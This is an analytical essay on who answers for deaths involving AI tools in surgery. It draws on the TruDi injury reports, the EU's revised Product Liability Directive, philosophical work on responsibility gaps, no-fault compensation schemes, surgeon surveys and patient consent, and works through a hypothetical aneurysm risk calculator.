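### The TruDi reports

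The best-known dispute over AI in the operating theatre concerns TruDi, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. Reuters investigated what followed, and Tuoi Tre News published its findings in full in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

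In the about three years that TruDi was on the market before the change, the FDA received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then the agency has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were reported injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly because the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one report a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and in two others patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

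These numbers are alarming, but they cannot show that the AI caused the injuries. The reports are unconfirmed, often lack detail and sometimes describe the same incident twice. More importantly, readers cannot tell from them how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi. Reports rose roughly ninefold, from eight in three years to 100 in about four. The rate per operation would be unchanged if surgeons used the system nine times as often in the later period, but it would have risen more than fourfold if use only doubled. Staff may also report more problems once they know that a product contains AI. A fair test would compare injuries per operation among similar patients before and after the AI was added, and check the software's records for errors in position.

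Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinus operation in June 2022 and alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, one of the main vessels supplying the brain. The same surgeon performed a similar operation on Donna Fernihough in May 2023, and one of her carotid arteries was also damaged. Her suit alleges that Acclarent lowered its safety standards to bring the new technology to market quickly and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of it. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them, and Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. Both suits were still in progress in February 2026.

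The principle also depends on separating what each party controls, which is difficult in this dispute. Acclarent says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. The surgeon had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. According to Fernihough's suit, the surgeon warned the company of unresolved problems before it added the AI. If so, both the surgeon and the company knew more than an ordinary user would. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave this warning, and a court order protects some of the relevant documents from publication. A patient who sues more for an explanation than for money may therefore find that the public cannot see the records produced in the case.

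Broader figures suggest that problems with AI devices extend beyond one product. The same Reuters report cites a study by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, who linked 60 AI devices authorised by the FDA to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the figure for devices authorised under similar rules. A recall can mean that a company corrected a minor fault before anyone was hurt, so the study is better evidence of hurried release than of injury. It covers AI devices in general, many of them for reading scans, and gives no separate rate for surgery.

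Most AI devices can be sold in the United States without being tested on patients, because their makers can cite an earlier device that had no AI. The FDA also has fewer specialists to examine them. People who spoke to Reuters said that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main review units were laid off or left in early 2025. When a regulator learns less about a device before its release, it matters more that the developer expects to pay for problems that appear afterwards.

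### The European rules on defective software

An injured patient who sues a developer has to prove facts that the developer knows and the patient does not. According to Medical Brief, Cohen, who co-wrote a report on AI tools in healthcare, has said that the patient may be unable to learn how the product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the bad outcome. The companies and clinicians may also blame one another, and contracts between them may have already shifted the liability.

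The European Union has rewritten its product liability law with such difficulties in mind. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. Both versions require a manufacturer to compensate people injured by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Lawyers had long disputed whether the 1985 rules covered software. The new directive expressly covers software, whether it runs on a hospital's machine or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

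A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its foreseeable uses, the needs of the group it is meant for, and its ability to keep learning after release. The family would argue that the aneurysm tool's risk score should work for frail old people, who make up a good part of the patients. The developer might answer that the tool's estimates were right on average. That answer would be much stronger if the developer had printed a warning about frailty, as in the surgeon variant.

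The rules on evidence could matter even more to the family. Once they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm. In the developer variant, an order for the company's test results would reveal the weakness that the documentation omitted.

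A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of such complexity. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

Causation may be the easier part of the aneurysm family's claim. With the correct figure of 12%, a surgeon following the usual rule would have monitored the aneurysm. On the invented figures, 94 of every 100 such women would never die of a rupture, so the patient would probably have survived. Under the directive, a third party's contribution, such as the surgeon's final choice, does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer may try to recover part of the money from the hospital or surgeon afterwards. A contract cannot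 limit the patient's claim either.

In most countries, manufacturers can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would not help the aneurysm tool's developer much, because the test is what could have been discovered, regardless of what the company knew, and comparing the tool's predictions with deaths among frail patients requires no new science.

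Hospitals are largely outside these rules. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case from Besançon, France, in which a faulty heated mattress burned a 13-year-old boy during an operation. It decided that the old directive did not govern the liability of a hospital that merely used a defective product, so France could keep its own rule making hospitals pay even when they were not at fault. Under the new directive, however, a hospital may count as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a tool, for example by retraining it on local patients in a way that affects its safety.

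A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped patients who accuse a hospital or clinician of carelessness. Courts could have ordered the users of high-risk AI systems, as well as their providers, to disclose evidence. In some cases courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. A patient who believes a hospital chose or monitored a tool badly must therefore rely on national negligence law. British patients get neither measure, since the UK still uses a 1987 statute based on the older European rules.

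### Slower innovation and careless surgeons

Developers warn that heavy liability will keep useful tools away from patients. This concern is serious because a company that must pay for every death its software causes, but receives no matching reward for each death it prevents, may exclude frail patients or stop making surgical software altogether.

Around 1990 the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, and patients sued the chemical companies that had supplied its raw materials. Several suppliers, which had earned little from each implant and faced enormous claims, stopped selling to implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found a large fall in new patents for medical implants afterward. A company that licenses a general-purpose language model to a small surgical software firm is in a comparable position and might respond to liability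 by forbidding surgical uses. This history is a weaker argument for limiting the liability of developers who make and sell their own surgical tools, because they profit from them directly.

Putting the liability on doctors also slows adoption. The AMA reports that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to use AI, and a surgeon who expects to pay for the software's errors has good reason to ignore it. But protecting doctors doesn't necessarily encourage better technology. In an earlier study, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that American laws limiting healthcare providers' liability were associated with less patenting of medical devices. A likely explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that prevent mistakes. If so, the complete protection some physicians want could reduce demand for safer tools.

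The other common objection is that surgeons will stop checking if somebody else pays. That would be a strong objection to a law that excused surgeons whatever they did, but under this principle they remain liable for negligence while the developer pays for defects. Both have a reason to be careful, and the surgeon who ignored a printed warning gains nothing from the developer's liability. Money is also a weaker motive than the objection assumes, since insurers or employers usually pay malpractice claims and surgeons also have to consider their patients, reputations and licences.

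*Defensive Medicine* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, compared patients in American military hospitals, where those on active duty could not sue for malpractice but their relatives could. The intensity of inpatient care was about 5% lower for patients who could not sue, and the study found no measurable worsening of their outcomes. That counts against the prediction that doctors become careless without the threat of a lawsuit. But the study concerned hospital care in general and involved no AI. Its doctors knew that their own judgment was the only check on the decision, whereas a surgeon shown a plausible number by an AI may find it easier to stop examining the case.

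## The view that no single party can fairly be blamed

Surgeons, hospitals and developers may each answer for what they controlled, but perhaps none of them controlled enough to deserve blame for a particular death. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when harm occurs and nobody meets the conditions for being fairly blamed.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with ordinary objects. People who burn down their own house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Instructions, whether written or just commonly understood, tell users what to expect from a product and so give them control over it. Machines that learn upset this arrangement, for the following reasons:

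1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The manufacturer of a learning machine does not write the rules that the machine follows. They come from data and experience, so the manufacturer cannot predict or control what the machine will do in a particular case.
3. The user cannot predict or control it either, and often cannot check it, because it has more information than the user or works too fast.
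4. Some of the harm that these machines cause therefore has no fair target of blame.

Matthias did not expect society to give up such machines, and concluded that moral practice and the law would have to deal with the gap.

One example in the paper is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. That choice was sensible, although a healthy person wrongly diagnosed with cancer suffers. A human expert could confirm every diagnosis, but Matthias rejected this remedy in a footnote because the program was for places that had no expert. In surgery an expert is always present, so the remedy is available, at least for outputs the expert can check. These include an overlay but not a mortality estimate.

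The claim about prediction fits surgical risk tools less well than it fits machines that keep learning in use, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. The American College of Surgeons' calculator changes only when the College updates it. Between updates, the same inputs give the same estimate, so a developer can test a fixed model like this on every past patient with available records. Matthias anticipated this reply, arguing that knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly does not rule out an error by one of them, and so cannot settle who is responsible for that error. But the aneurysm tool's fault is a statistical one that affects a whole group of patients, so testing the tool on that group would reveal it.

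### Where the aneurysm case leaves a gap

None of the three variants of the aneurysm case contains a responsibility gap, because in each one somebody knew about the weakness and could have acted on it. The developer's silence may look like a gap to the family, because they cannot find out what the company knew. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* distinguishes this difficulty in identifying who is to blame from a misalignment of control. In the developer variant, the company's records would show who was at fault.

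The basic case is harder, because nobody knew that the tool failed in frail patients. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, accept ignorance as an excuse only if the person is not to blame for it. Here the surgeon did not ask about frailty, and the developer never tested for it. Both deserve some criticism, but neither failing seems as serious as a patient's death, especially as asking might not have changed the surgeon's decision. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that people feel a case calls for. By that definition, the basic case has a partial gap.

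A complete responsibility gap requires a different case. Suppose the tool is accurate for frail patients in general but predicts a 3% risk of death instead of 12% for a rare combination of conditions that affects one patient in 1,000 and has no outward sign. A developer with 5,000 test patients would have about five of these. As with the surgeon's five frail patients a year, there is about a 50% chance that all five would survive, and even one death would prove little. A careful developer could miss the fault, no hospital would treat enough such patients to find it, and the surgeon would see nothing unusual. If one of these patients dies, Matthias's conclusion holds. But the gap arises mostly because the combination is rare, and a printed risk table could fail in the same way. An opaque model makes the fault harder to find because nobody can inspect it to see which combinations it handles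 badly.

### What can be missing besides blame

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps that the debate often treats as a single problem. They point out that large organisations produced such gaps long before machine learning, because so many people contribute to each outcome.

The gap described so far is a gap in blame, which they call culpability. A gap in moral accountability arises when people can no longer explain their own decisions to each other. Their example is a doctor who uses diagnostic software when neither the doctor nor the software's designers can follow how it works. The aneurysm surgeon can explain why they trusted the 3%, but perhaps not why the tool produced it.

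A gap in public accountability arises when a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens because technical staff and outside contractors now make the real choices. For example, if a public hospital offered aneurysm repair only to patients whose predicted risk was below 5%, the company's choices about what to include in the risk score would help determine who gets surgery. Public officials might be unable to justify those choices.

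The remaining gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. It arises when people do not realise they have this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. This describes the basic aneurysm case better than a gap in blame does. Before the operation, nobody thought it was their job to check the tool on frail patients, which is largely why it is so hard to say afterwards who failed to do it. This gap is also the easiest to close, because a hospital can assign the job before anyone is hurt.

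### Critics who deny the gap

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap, and treats responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. Other critics argue that people who delegate a task remain responsible for the result. Lang and colleagues attribute this position to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci and illustrate it with a hospital that uses software to run a lottery for scarce resources. The hospital's staff are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. Surgeons who knowingly use an imperfect tool have likewise accepted a risk, and surgeons routinely answer for the risks they accept. Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, suggests that talk of gaps in medicine mainly reveals obligations that professionals have independently of AI.

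Surgery has also always harmed some patients through no one's fault. Lang and colleagues mention a patient who had a severe allergic reaction to a dye after brain surgery, which one study found in 1–3% of patients. The philosophers Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges and buildings, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They argue that society accepts this if the risk is as low as is technically feasible and falls fairly on the people exposed to it.

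Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but reply that the comparison with a bridge assumes we know which precautions are reasonable. Engineers know this for bridges, but it is still unsettled for AI. If technical experts set the standard alone, they may honestly conclude that nobody is to blame because they did everything they expected of themselves. Courts in medical cases have moved away from relying on professional opinion alone for a similar reason, as in the English case *Bolitho*. Lang and colleagues also see a weakness in the argument from delegation. Staff who run a lottery have already decided how to choose and leave only the drawing to the machine, whereas a clinician given a risk estimate or diagnosis by an AI still has to weigh it against their own judgment and decide.

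The comparison with ordinary surgical risk holds only when the estimate is accurate. A fitter patient who dies after an accurate 3% estimate was unlucky, as some surgical patients have always been. Patients have a real choice about an unavoidable risk if it is described to them accurately, but the frail patient did not have that choice because she agreed to a 3% risk when hers was 12%.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that they are sometimes welcome. The argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something morally important. It may apply to allocating a scarce donor organ, but it has little relevance to the aneurysm patient, for whom one option was safer than the other.

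### Taking on responsibility in advance

Lang and colleagues think people should fill the gaps voluntarily. In their main example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI with a better record is confident that it is benign. The radiologist has disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, so does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer.

On this view, the radiologist does not deserve full blame, and four tasks are left unassigned: anticipating where the tool will fail, explaining its output to patients, answering for the harm, and preventing a repetition. Developers should anticipate failures and prevent repetitions, while clinicians and hospitals should explain the output and answer for the harm. The radiologist would admit relying on technology that is rarely wrong, acknowledge the grave harm this caused, and apologise. The hospital might help with the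 family's losses even if it saw no malpractice, and the company would use the error to improve the model.

People who chose to build or buy an opaque tool, knowing that it would sometimes fail in ways they could not foresee, have a reason to take responsibility for a failure even if they are not to blame for it. Lang and colleagues hold that refusing would be wrong, but that nobody could blame a person who refused. The patient's family therefore has a weak claim. If lawyers advise the company that built the tool to stay silent, the family can say that the company ought to speak but cannot make it do so.

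The radiology example applies only partly to the aneurysm case. The radiologist had good evidence that the AI was the better judge, while the surgeon had no evidence about how the tool performed in frail patients, so the surgeon has their own omission to apologise for. A risk score is also easier to correct than the image-reading models that Lang and colleagues have in mind, because the developer can add a measure of frailty and compare the new estimates with actual deaths.

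*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes three levels of accountability. Each organisation answers separately for its product, such as the model or the treatment plan, and for the process by which it made that product. The clinicians and the AI team then answer jointly for the decision about the patient, which leaves unclear whom the family should contact. The aneurysm tool's developer would have to justify the score's accuracy, produce records of what it tested and why, and share accountability for the decision to operate. Bagave and colleagues note that this is hard in practice because hospitals and AI companies have separate supervisors and no body oversees the whole chain. They also acknowledge that the framework has no empirical grounding yet, and they leave open how much accountability the parties can share.

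For heart and chest surgery, Leivaditis and colleagues assign more responsibility to the surgeon, in line with what 18 surgeons said in focus groups. The surgeon or surgical team must judge whether the tool suits the patient, accept or reject its output with reasons, and recognise when it fails. Developers are responsible for design, validation and warnings, and hospitals for purchasing, local checks and training. Under this division, surgeons cannot use "the AI told me to" as a defence, nor can others use the surgeon as a "liability sink" for faults in the software or in how the hospital introduced it.

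This division of responsibility depends on the parties sharing information, since a surgeon cannot judge whether a tool suits a frail patient if the developer has not published how it performs in such patients. It is least precise about monitoring after release, which Leivaditis and colleagues assign to the hospital, the developer and the regulator together. In the basic aneurysm case, monitoring could have revealed the error, but nobody did it. The framework has not yet had a prospective trial.

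### Whether sharing leaves each party answering for little

If several parties share responsibility for a death, each might seem to answer for only a fraction of it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects this picture and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. In this account, people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. The example is a lorry driver, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but the parents are entitled to ask what happened, and a driver who dismissed the death as bad luck would wrong them again. (Some philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker holds that the driver is not answerable, since the accident reflects no judgment that the driver should reconsider.)

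Responsibility of this kind does not shrink as more people share it. If it takes two assassins' bullets to kill someone, each assassin is responsible for the death, not just for one of the wounds. The surgeon and the developer are in a similar position, though neither meant any harm. The wrong estimate and the surgeon's decision to rely on it were both necessary for the death, so each of them must answer to the family for the whole death.

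This argument is convincing about what people owe after a death. It concerns the duty to answer, so it is compatible with Matthias's conclusion. Several people may owe an explanation even if nobody is to blame. But the argument does not show how sharing responsibility affects what people do beforehand. Suppose a developer with sole responsibility for checking the tool on frail patients would do so 90% of the time. If the developer, the hospital and the regulator share that duty, each may rely on the others and do the check only half the time. The chance that nobody does it is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, compared with 10% when the developer alone is responsible. These figures are invented and treat the three decisions as independent. The chance would be higher if the same reason led all three to skip the check.

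To avoid this, an agreement would have to assign each duty to one party, even if others help, and state what counts as fulfilling it. For the aneurysm tool, it might contain these terms.

| Duty | Who holds it | What the agreement would state |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer | Publish predicted and actual deaths among frail patients, or print a notice that the tool is untested in them |
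| Monitoring in use | Hospital | Compare predictions with deaths in each series of 50 frail patients, and suspend the tool for this group if four or more die |
| Passing on warnings | Developer | Send any confirmed fault to every hospital that uses the tool within ten days |
| Applying the estimate | Surgeon | Check whether the testing covered patients like this one, and record the reason for relying on the estimate |
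| Answering the family | Surgeon | Meet the family and explain the decision, using records that the hospital and developer must supply |

If everyone kept to these terms, the basic case could not arise in its original form. Either the developer would test the tool on frail patients and probably find the weakness, or it would disclose that it hadn't tested the tool on them, and the surgeon would read this. If the developer did neither, it would have broken a specific promise, and the family would know whom to blame.

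The terms also need to be realistic. A hospital that operates on five frail patients a year would take ten years to reach 50, so small hospitals would have to pool their results or leave the monitoring to the developer. The agreement should name who takes over if the developer closes or sells the product, and who holds any duty it doesn't mention. The hospital is a reasonable choice to hold those unlisted duties, because it can stop using the tool. The agreement should also cover university researchers who build a model and then hand it to someone else. Willem, Buyx and Müller (2025), in *Publication on Responsibility in Healthcare AI*, announce a study of how such researchers see their role, and use the phrase "suspended responsibility". A developer with more bargaining power than its customers may exclude its own duties from the agreement, as some already do with indemnity clauses.

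### Compensation without proof of fault

No agreement would help the patient with the rare combination of conditions, because she would die even if everyone kept to it. Matthias noted that society usually spreads the cost of such accidents through insurance and taxation. A no-fault scheme does this by paying injured patients or their families without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless.

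Some countries already have general schemes for medical injuries, though these were not designed for AI. Since 2005, New Zealand has covered treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault, and in return it largely bars lawsuits for compensation. Sweden's Patient Injury Act (1996) allows compensation if hindsight shows that another available treatment would have met the patient's needs with less risk. This rule could help the aneurysm family, because the true risk of 12% would count even though nobody knew it at the time.

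If a scheme for AI injuries paid only when the tool was wrong, families would still have to prove the error, and they could not do that from a single death. If it paid whenever a surgeon had used AI, it would also cover the three in a hundred fitter patients who die after an accurate estimate, but not patients who die after the same operation without AI. That difference would be hard to justify. A scheme for treatment injuries in general avoids the problem but costs more.

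Money can replace lost income and pay for care or a funeral, and a family may receive it sooner if they do not have to sue. Surgeons might also speak more openly if payment did not depend on proving them careless. But a family could receive a fair sum and never learn why the tool gave 3%, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that deciding who pays does not settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next injury.

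How a compensation scheme affects prevention depends on who funds it. If taxpayers do, a developer has as little reason to correct its tool as it would if its customers indemnified it. A levy on developers that rose with the number of injuries would give them a reason, but the scheme would then have to identify which tools were causing injuries. It would need investigators with access to the developer's test results and the hospital's records, and they could also tell the family what had gone wrong. Without these investigators, the fund could compensate one family while other hospitals kept using the same estimate.

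## Why surgeons call transparency a barrier, and what patients should be told

Investigators usually become involved after a patient has been harmed. The surgeon and the patient need different information about the tool, and they need it earlier, while they can still choose to monitor the aneurysm instead of treating it.

### What the surgeon, the patient and the investigator need

The surgeon needs transparency to check the tool's advice. For the aneurysm patient, the most useful fact would be how closely the tool's past estimates matched deaths among frail people. In the basic case, nobody had made that comparison, but the surgeon could still have found out whether the tool takes frailty into account at all. When somebody types the patient's details into a form, the surgeon can easily check whether frailty is on it. This is harder when the software takes the details from the hospital's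 records, because the surgeon may never see which ones it used.

The patient needs transparency to consent. She agreed to surgery believing that her risk of dying was 3%. She needed to know that this figure might not apply to someone as frail as she was, and telling her only that a computer had calculated it would not have made that clear. Only the surgeon was likely to tell her, but the surgeon had never asked whether the figure applied to her, so her consent was not informed.

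The investigator needs transparency to reconstruct what happened. A good record of the consultation would show the software version, the patient's details, the estimate of 3% and when the surgeon saw it. An investigator could find nothing wrong in that record and conclude that the patient was unlucky. To find the error, the investigator would also need the hospital's results for other frail patients and the developer's own tests. In the developer variant, those tests would be decisive.

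Recording more of the operation would not help much, because the aneurysm surgeon made the mistake in the clinic, before such a recording would start. *Balancing Ethics and Innovation* (De Simone, Deeken and Catena, 2025) describes one recording system, the OR Black Box, which captures sound, video, vital signs and equipment data in the operating room. The name refers to aircraft flight recorders, not opaque AI models. Hospitals use the system to study failures of communication and equipment.

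Investigations may also become harder as a tool becomes routine. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center in Houston, including clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates. Some participants feared that staff who rely on a tool for years will forget how they made the decision without it, leaving few people able to audit the tool independently.

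### How transparency became a standard concern

Cobianchi, Verde and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Surgery*, produced an early expert consensus on the ethics of surgical AI. Twelve experts in fields including surgery, radiology, ethics, computer science and management completed questionnaires and discussed the results over five rounds until they agreed. They started from a European Commission expert group's 2019 guidelines, which set seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency and accountability.

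On transparency, the experts wanted openness about a tool's training data, algorithm and business model. They also expected surgeons to judge whether a model suits their own patients before using it, and asked developers to report their data clearly enough for surgeons to do so. Clear reporting is the right request for the aneurysm tool, because a surgeon who operates on five frail patients a year has too few results to test it, but could read in a published report that its data included hardly any frail patients.

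The experts discussed opaque models under another requirement, technical robustness. They acknowledged that even full disclosure of an algorithm often doesn't explain its output, and that users often can't tell in advance which patients an accurate model will fail for. They listed several parties who could be held accountable, including the surgeon, the manufacturer, whoever maintains the algorithm, the hospital and the owners of the data, but left the choice among them to future regulation.

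Three years later, De Simone and colleagues reviewed 67 sources on AI in surgery and emergency care and sorted the ethical concerns into six themes, again including transparency and accountability. They consider opacity especially serious in emergencies, when a surgeon must justify a decision quickly. In one of their scenarios, a risk calculator called POTTER underestimates the danger to a patient, so the surgeon joins two ends of bowel instead of choosing a safer operation, and the join fails. The reviewers would hold the surgeon primarily liable, but would extend liability to the developer and the institution if biased data had caused the error.

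The review also lists what an explanation should give clinicians: the main features behind the output, the data that contributed to it, how the features interact and, in some cases, the structure of the model. The first item might have shown the aneurysm surgeon that frailty played no part in the estimate. Nothing on the list would have shown how many frail patients had died. (Whether explanations improve surgeons' decisions is a separate question.)

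These publications show that experts worry about transparency, but they are weak evidence that it matters more than other obstacles. The twelve experts had transparency on their list before they began. De Simone and colleagues included only articles that dealt with at least one ethical, legal or governance issue. The 2022 consensus was also among their key sources, so their review does not independently confirm the consensus.

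### What surgeons answered in surveys

If opacity were the main obstacle, surgeons should name it when asked what holds AI back. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* (Kinross, Lam and colleagues, 2025) analysed 122 complete questionnaires from members of the colorectal surgeons' association for Great Britain and Ireland. *Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery* (Braunstein, Farooq and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 94 people in Ireland, including 59 medical students, 17 surgical trainees and only 14 consultants. *Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery* (Lünse, Wisotzky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 323 replies from the 3,831 surgeons it invited at university hospitals in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The largest survey, *Surgeons' perspectives on artificial intelligence to support clinical decision-making*, which Cobianchi also helped to lead,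 drew 650 trauma and emergency surgeons from 71 countries, 39% of them from Italy.

| Survey | The question | Leading answers | Answers about transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinross and colleagues | Do you agree that this is a barrier or concern? | Lack of regulatory guidance 86.1%, lack of AI education 79.5%, cost 78.7%, liability 76.2% | No figure in the text |
| Braunstein and colleagues | What are the barriers to AI in surgery? | Lack of evidence 33.7%, fear of malpractice 28.3%, lack of training 22.8% | Separate question: 19.4% extremely concerned, 26.9% concerned, 23.7% slightly concerned, 26.9% neutral |
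| Lünse and colleagues | Which barriers and requirements apply? (several answers allowed) | Barriers: poor integration with existing systems 77.1%, legal and data-protection uncertainty 65.9%, lack of validated applications 59.1% | Among requirements only: 58.5%, behind reliability (76.2%), a clear legal framework (72.1%) and better infrastructure (68.4%) |
| *Surgeons’ perspectives* | How important is each of 11 decision aids, from 1 to 5? | Training 4.40, guidelines 4.25, multidisciplinary meetings 4.19, AI 3.56 | None among the reported questions |

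The percentages in different rows are not comparable. The colorectal surgeons could agree with every item, whereas the three leading answers in Ireland add up to only 85%, which suggests that respondents there each chose one. The difference between 86.1% and 33.7% may therefore reflect the question format as much as the strength of opinion. Only 8.7% of the surgeons invited to the survey in Germany, Austria and Switzerland responded, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to respond.

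The order of the answers within each survey is more informative, and opacity is not the leading obstacle in any of them. This does not prove that surgeons find transparency unimportant, because the two surveys that measured concern about it did so separately from their questions about barriers. The surgeons in the German-speaking countries did rank transparency below reliability. Many of them might accept software they cannot follow if it worked well, connected to the hospital's systems and was legally safe to use.

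Some published conclusions go beyond what surgeons were asked in the surveys. *Surgeons' perspectives* recommends that developers gain surgeons' trust by establishing transparency, although none of its reported questions tested whether a lack of transparency had caused the distrust. A more direct finding was that only 17% of respondents could adequately describe what AI means in surgery. Braunstein and colleagues see a generational divide because 47% of trainees (eight people) were "extremely concerned" about transparency, while 42.9% of consultants (six people) were only "slightly concerned". An earlier survey, *Knowledge, attitude, and practice of artificial intelligence in emergency and trauma surgery* (De Simone, Abu-Zidan and colleagues, 2022), lists a lack of transparency among the limits of AI decision support. This point came from other literature. The survey's 200 respondents, 2%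 of those invited, had answered questions about their knowledge of AI and its usefulness.

Some of the leading answers do concern transparency in the wider sense. When surgeons complain of too little evidence or too few validated applications, they are saying that they cannot tell whether the tools work. Either somebody has the evidence and has not published it, or nobody has done the study. Openness solves only the first problem. The developer variant is an example of that problem, because the company knew about the weakness. In the basic aneurysm case, even a fully open developer could have disclosed only that it had never tested the tool on frail patients, though that would still have been worth knowing.

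The trauma surgeons also rated 13 difficulties in making clinical decisions. The third highest, at 3.51 out of 5, was that patients often hear about expected outcomes for whole populations, with no adjustment for their own risk. The aneurysm patient's 3% was one of these unadjusted figures. A printed risk table can mislead a patient in the same way, so part of what people call the opacity of AI is a problem with population averages that existed before AI.

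All these surveys concern what surgeons think of AI or what keeps them from using it, but accountability is more about what happens once they do use it. A surgeon may readily adopt an opaque tool because it is quick and usually right, and discover only after a patient dies that nobody can explain its estimate. Opacity may therefore make it much harder to answer a family's questions, even if it only slightly discourages surgeons from adopting AI.

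### Whether surgeons should tell patients about AI

The UK Supreme Court set the current British test for consent in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). A doctor had not told a diabetic woman of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The court held that doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternatives and about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Many American states use a similar test. The dispute over AI is whether the use of a tool can itself be material.

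*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons, recommends that surgeons tell patients what the AI does, how care might differ without it, and how the surgeon will check or override its output. Surgeons should also disclose their training with the tool, and should probably discuss risks that the AI adds, such as a technical fault, a breach of privacy, or a biased model that gives the patient a poor recommendation. Kinross and colleagues want patients to know whether a tool is experimental or validated, particularly if it changes the risks of treatment.

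Several of the clinicians and developers in Houston were sceptical of disclosure. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons need permission to use a specific type of suture, and what they should do if the patient insists on one the surgeon considers worse. The same participant wondered whether an on-call doctor who looks something up at night must disclose that too. Others thought a risk calculator needs no disclosure because it assists only the physician. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* accepts that doctors have never had to ask permission before using a technology for diagnosis or treatment. But it recommends telling patients about AI, because silence could undermine consent and public confidence.

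The comparison with sutures does not fit the aneurysm case. Surgeons use sutures to carry out an operation the patient has already chosen, whereas the calculator's 3% estimate was one of this patient's reasons for choosing hers. The surgeon also told her the estimate, so the calculator did not assist only the physician. The comparison fits an established overlay that helps a surgeon position a stent-graft better, but not an experimental one that has been used on only a few patients.

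Radiologists are similarly divided. In *From resistance to reliance*, a study of 18 radiologists, ten said that patients should know about AI and be able to consent to its use. Five saw no need to mention AI if a radiologist reviews the result, and compared it to the image processing that patients never hear about. That argument is weaker for a surgical risk score, because the surgeon has no scan to check it against.

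A sensible middle position is to disclose AI in proportion to its effect on the decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a narrative review, generally favours telling patients when AI meaningfully influences their diagnosis, prognosis, choice of treatment or counselling, without requiring a separate consent form for every background algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, also a narrative review, proposes five levels of safeguards that increase with a tool's clinical influence. Patients would be told about the aneurysm tool under either approach.

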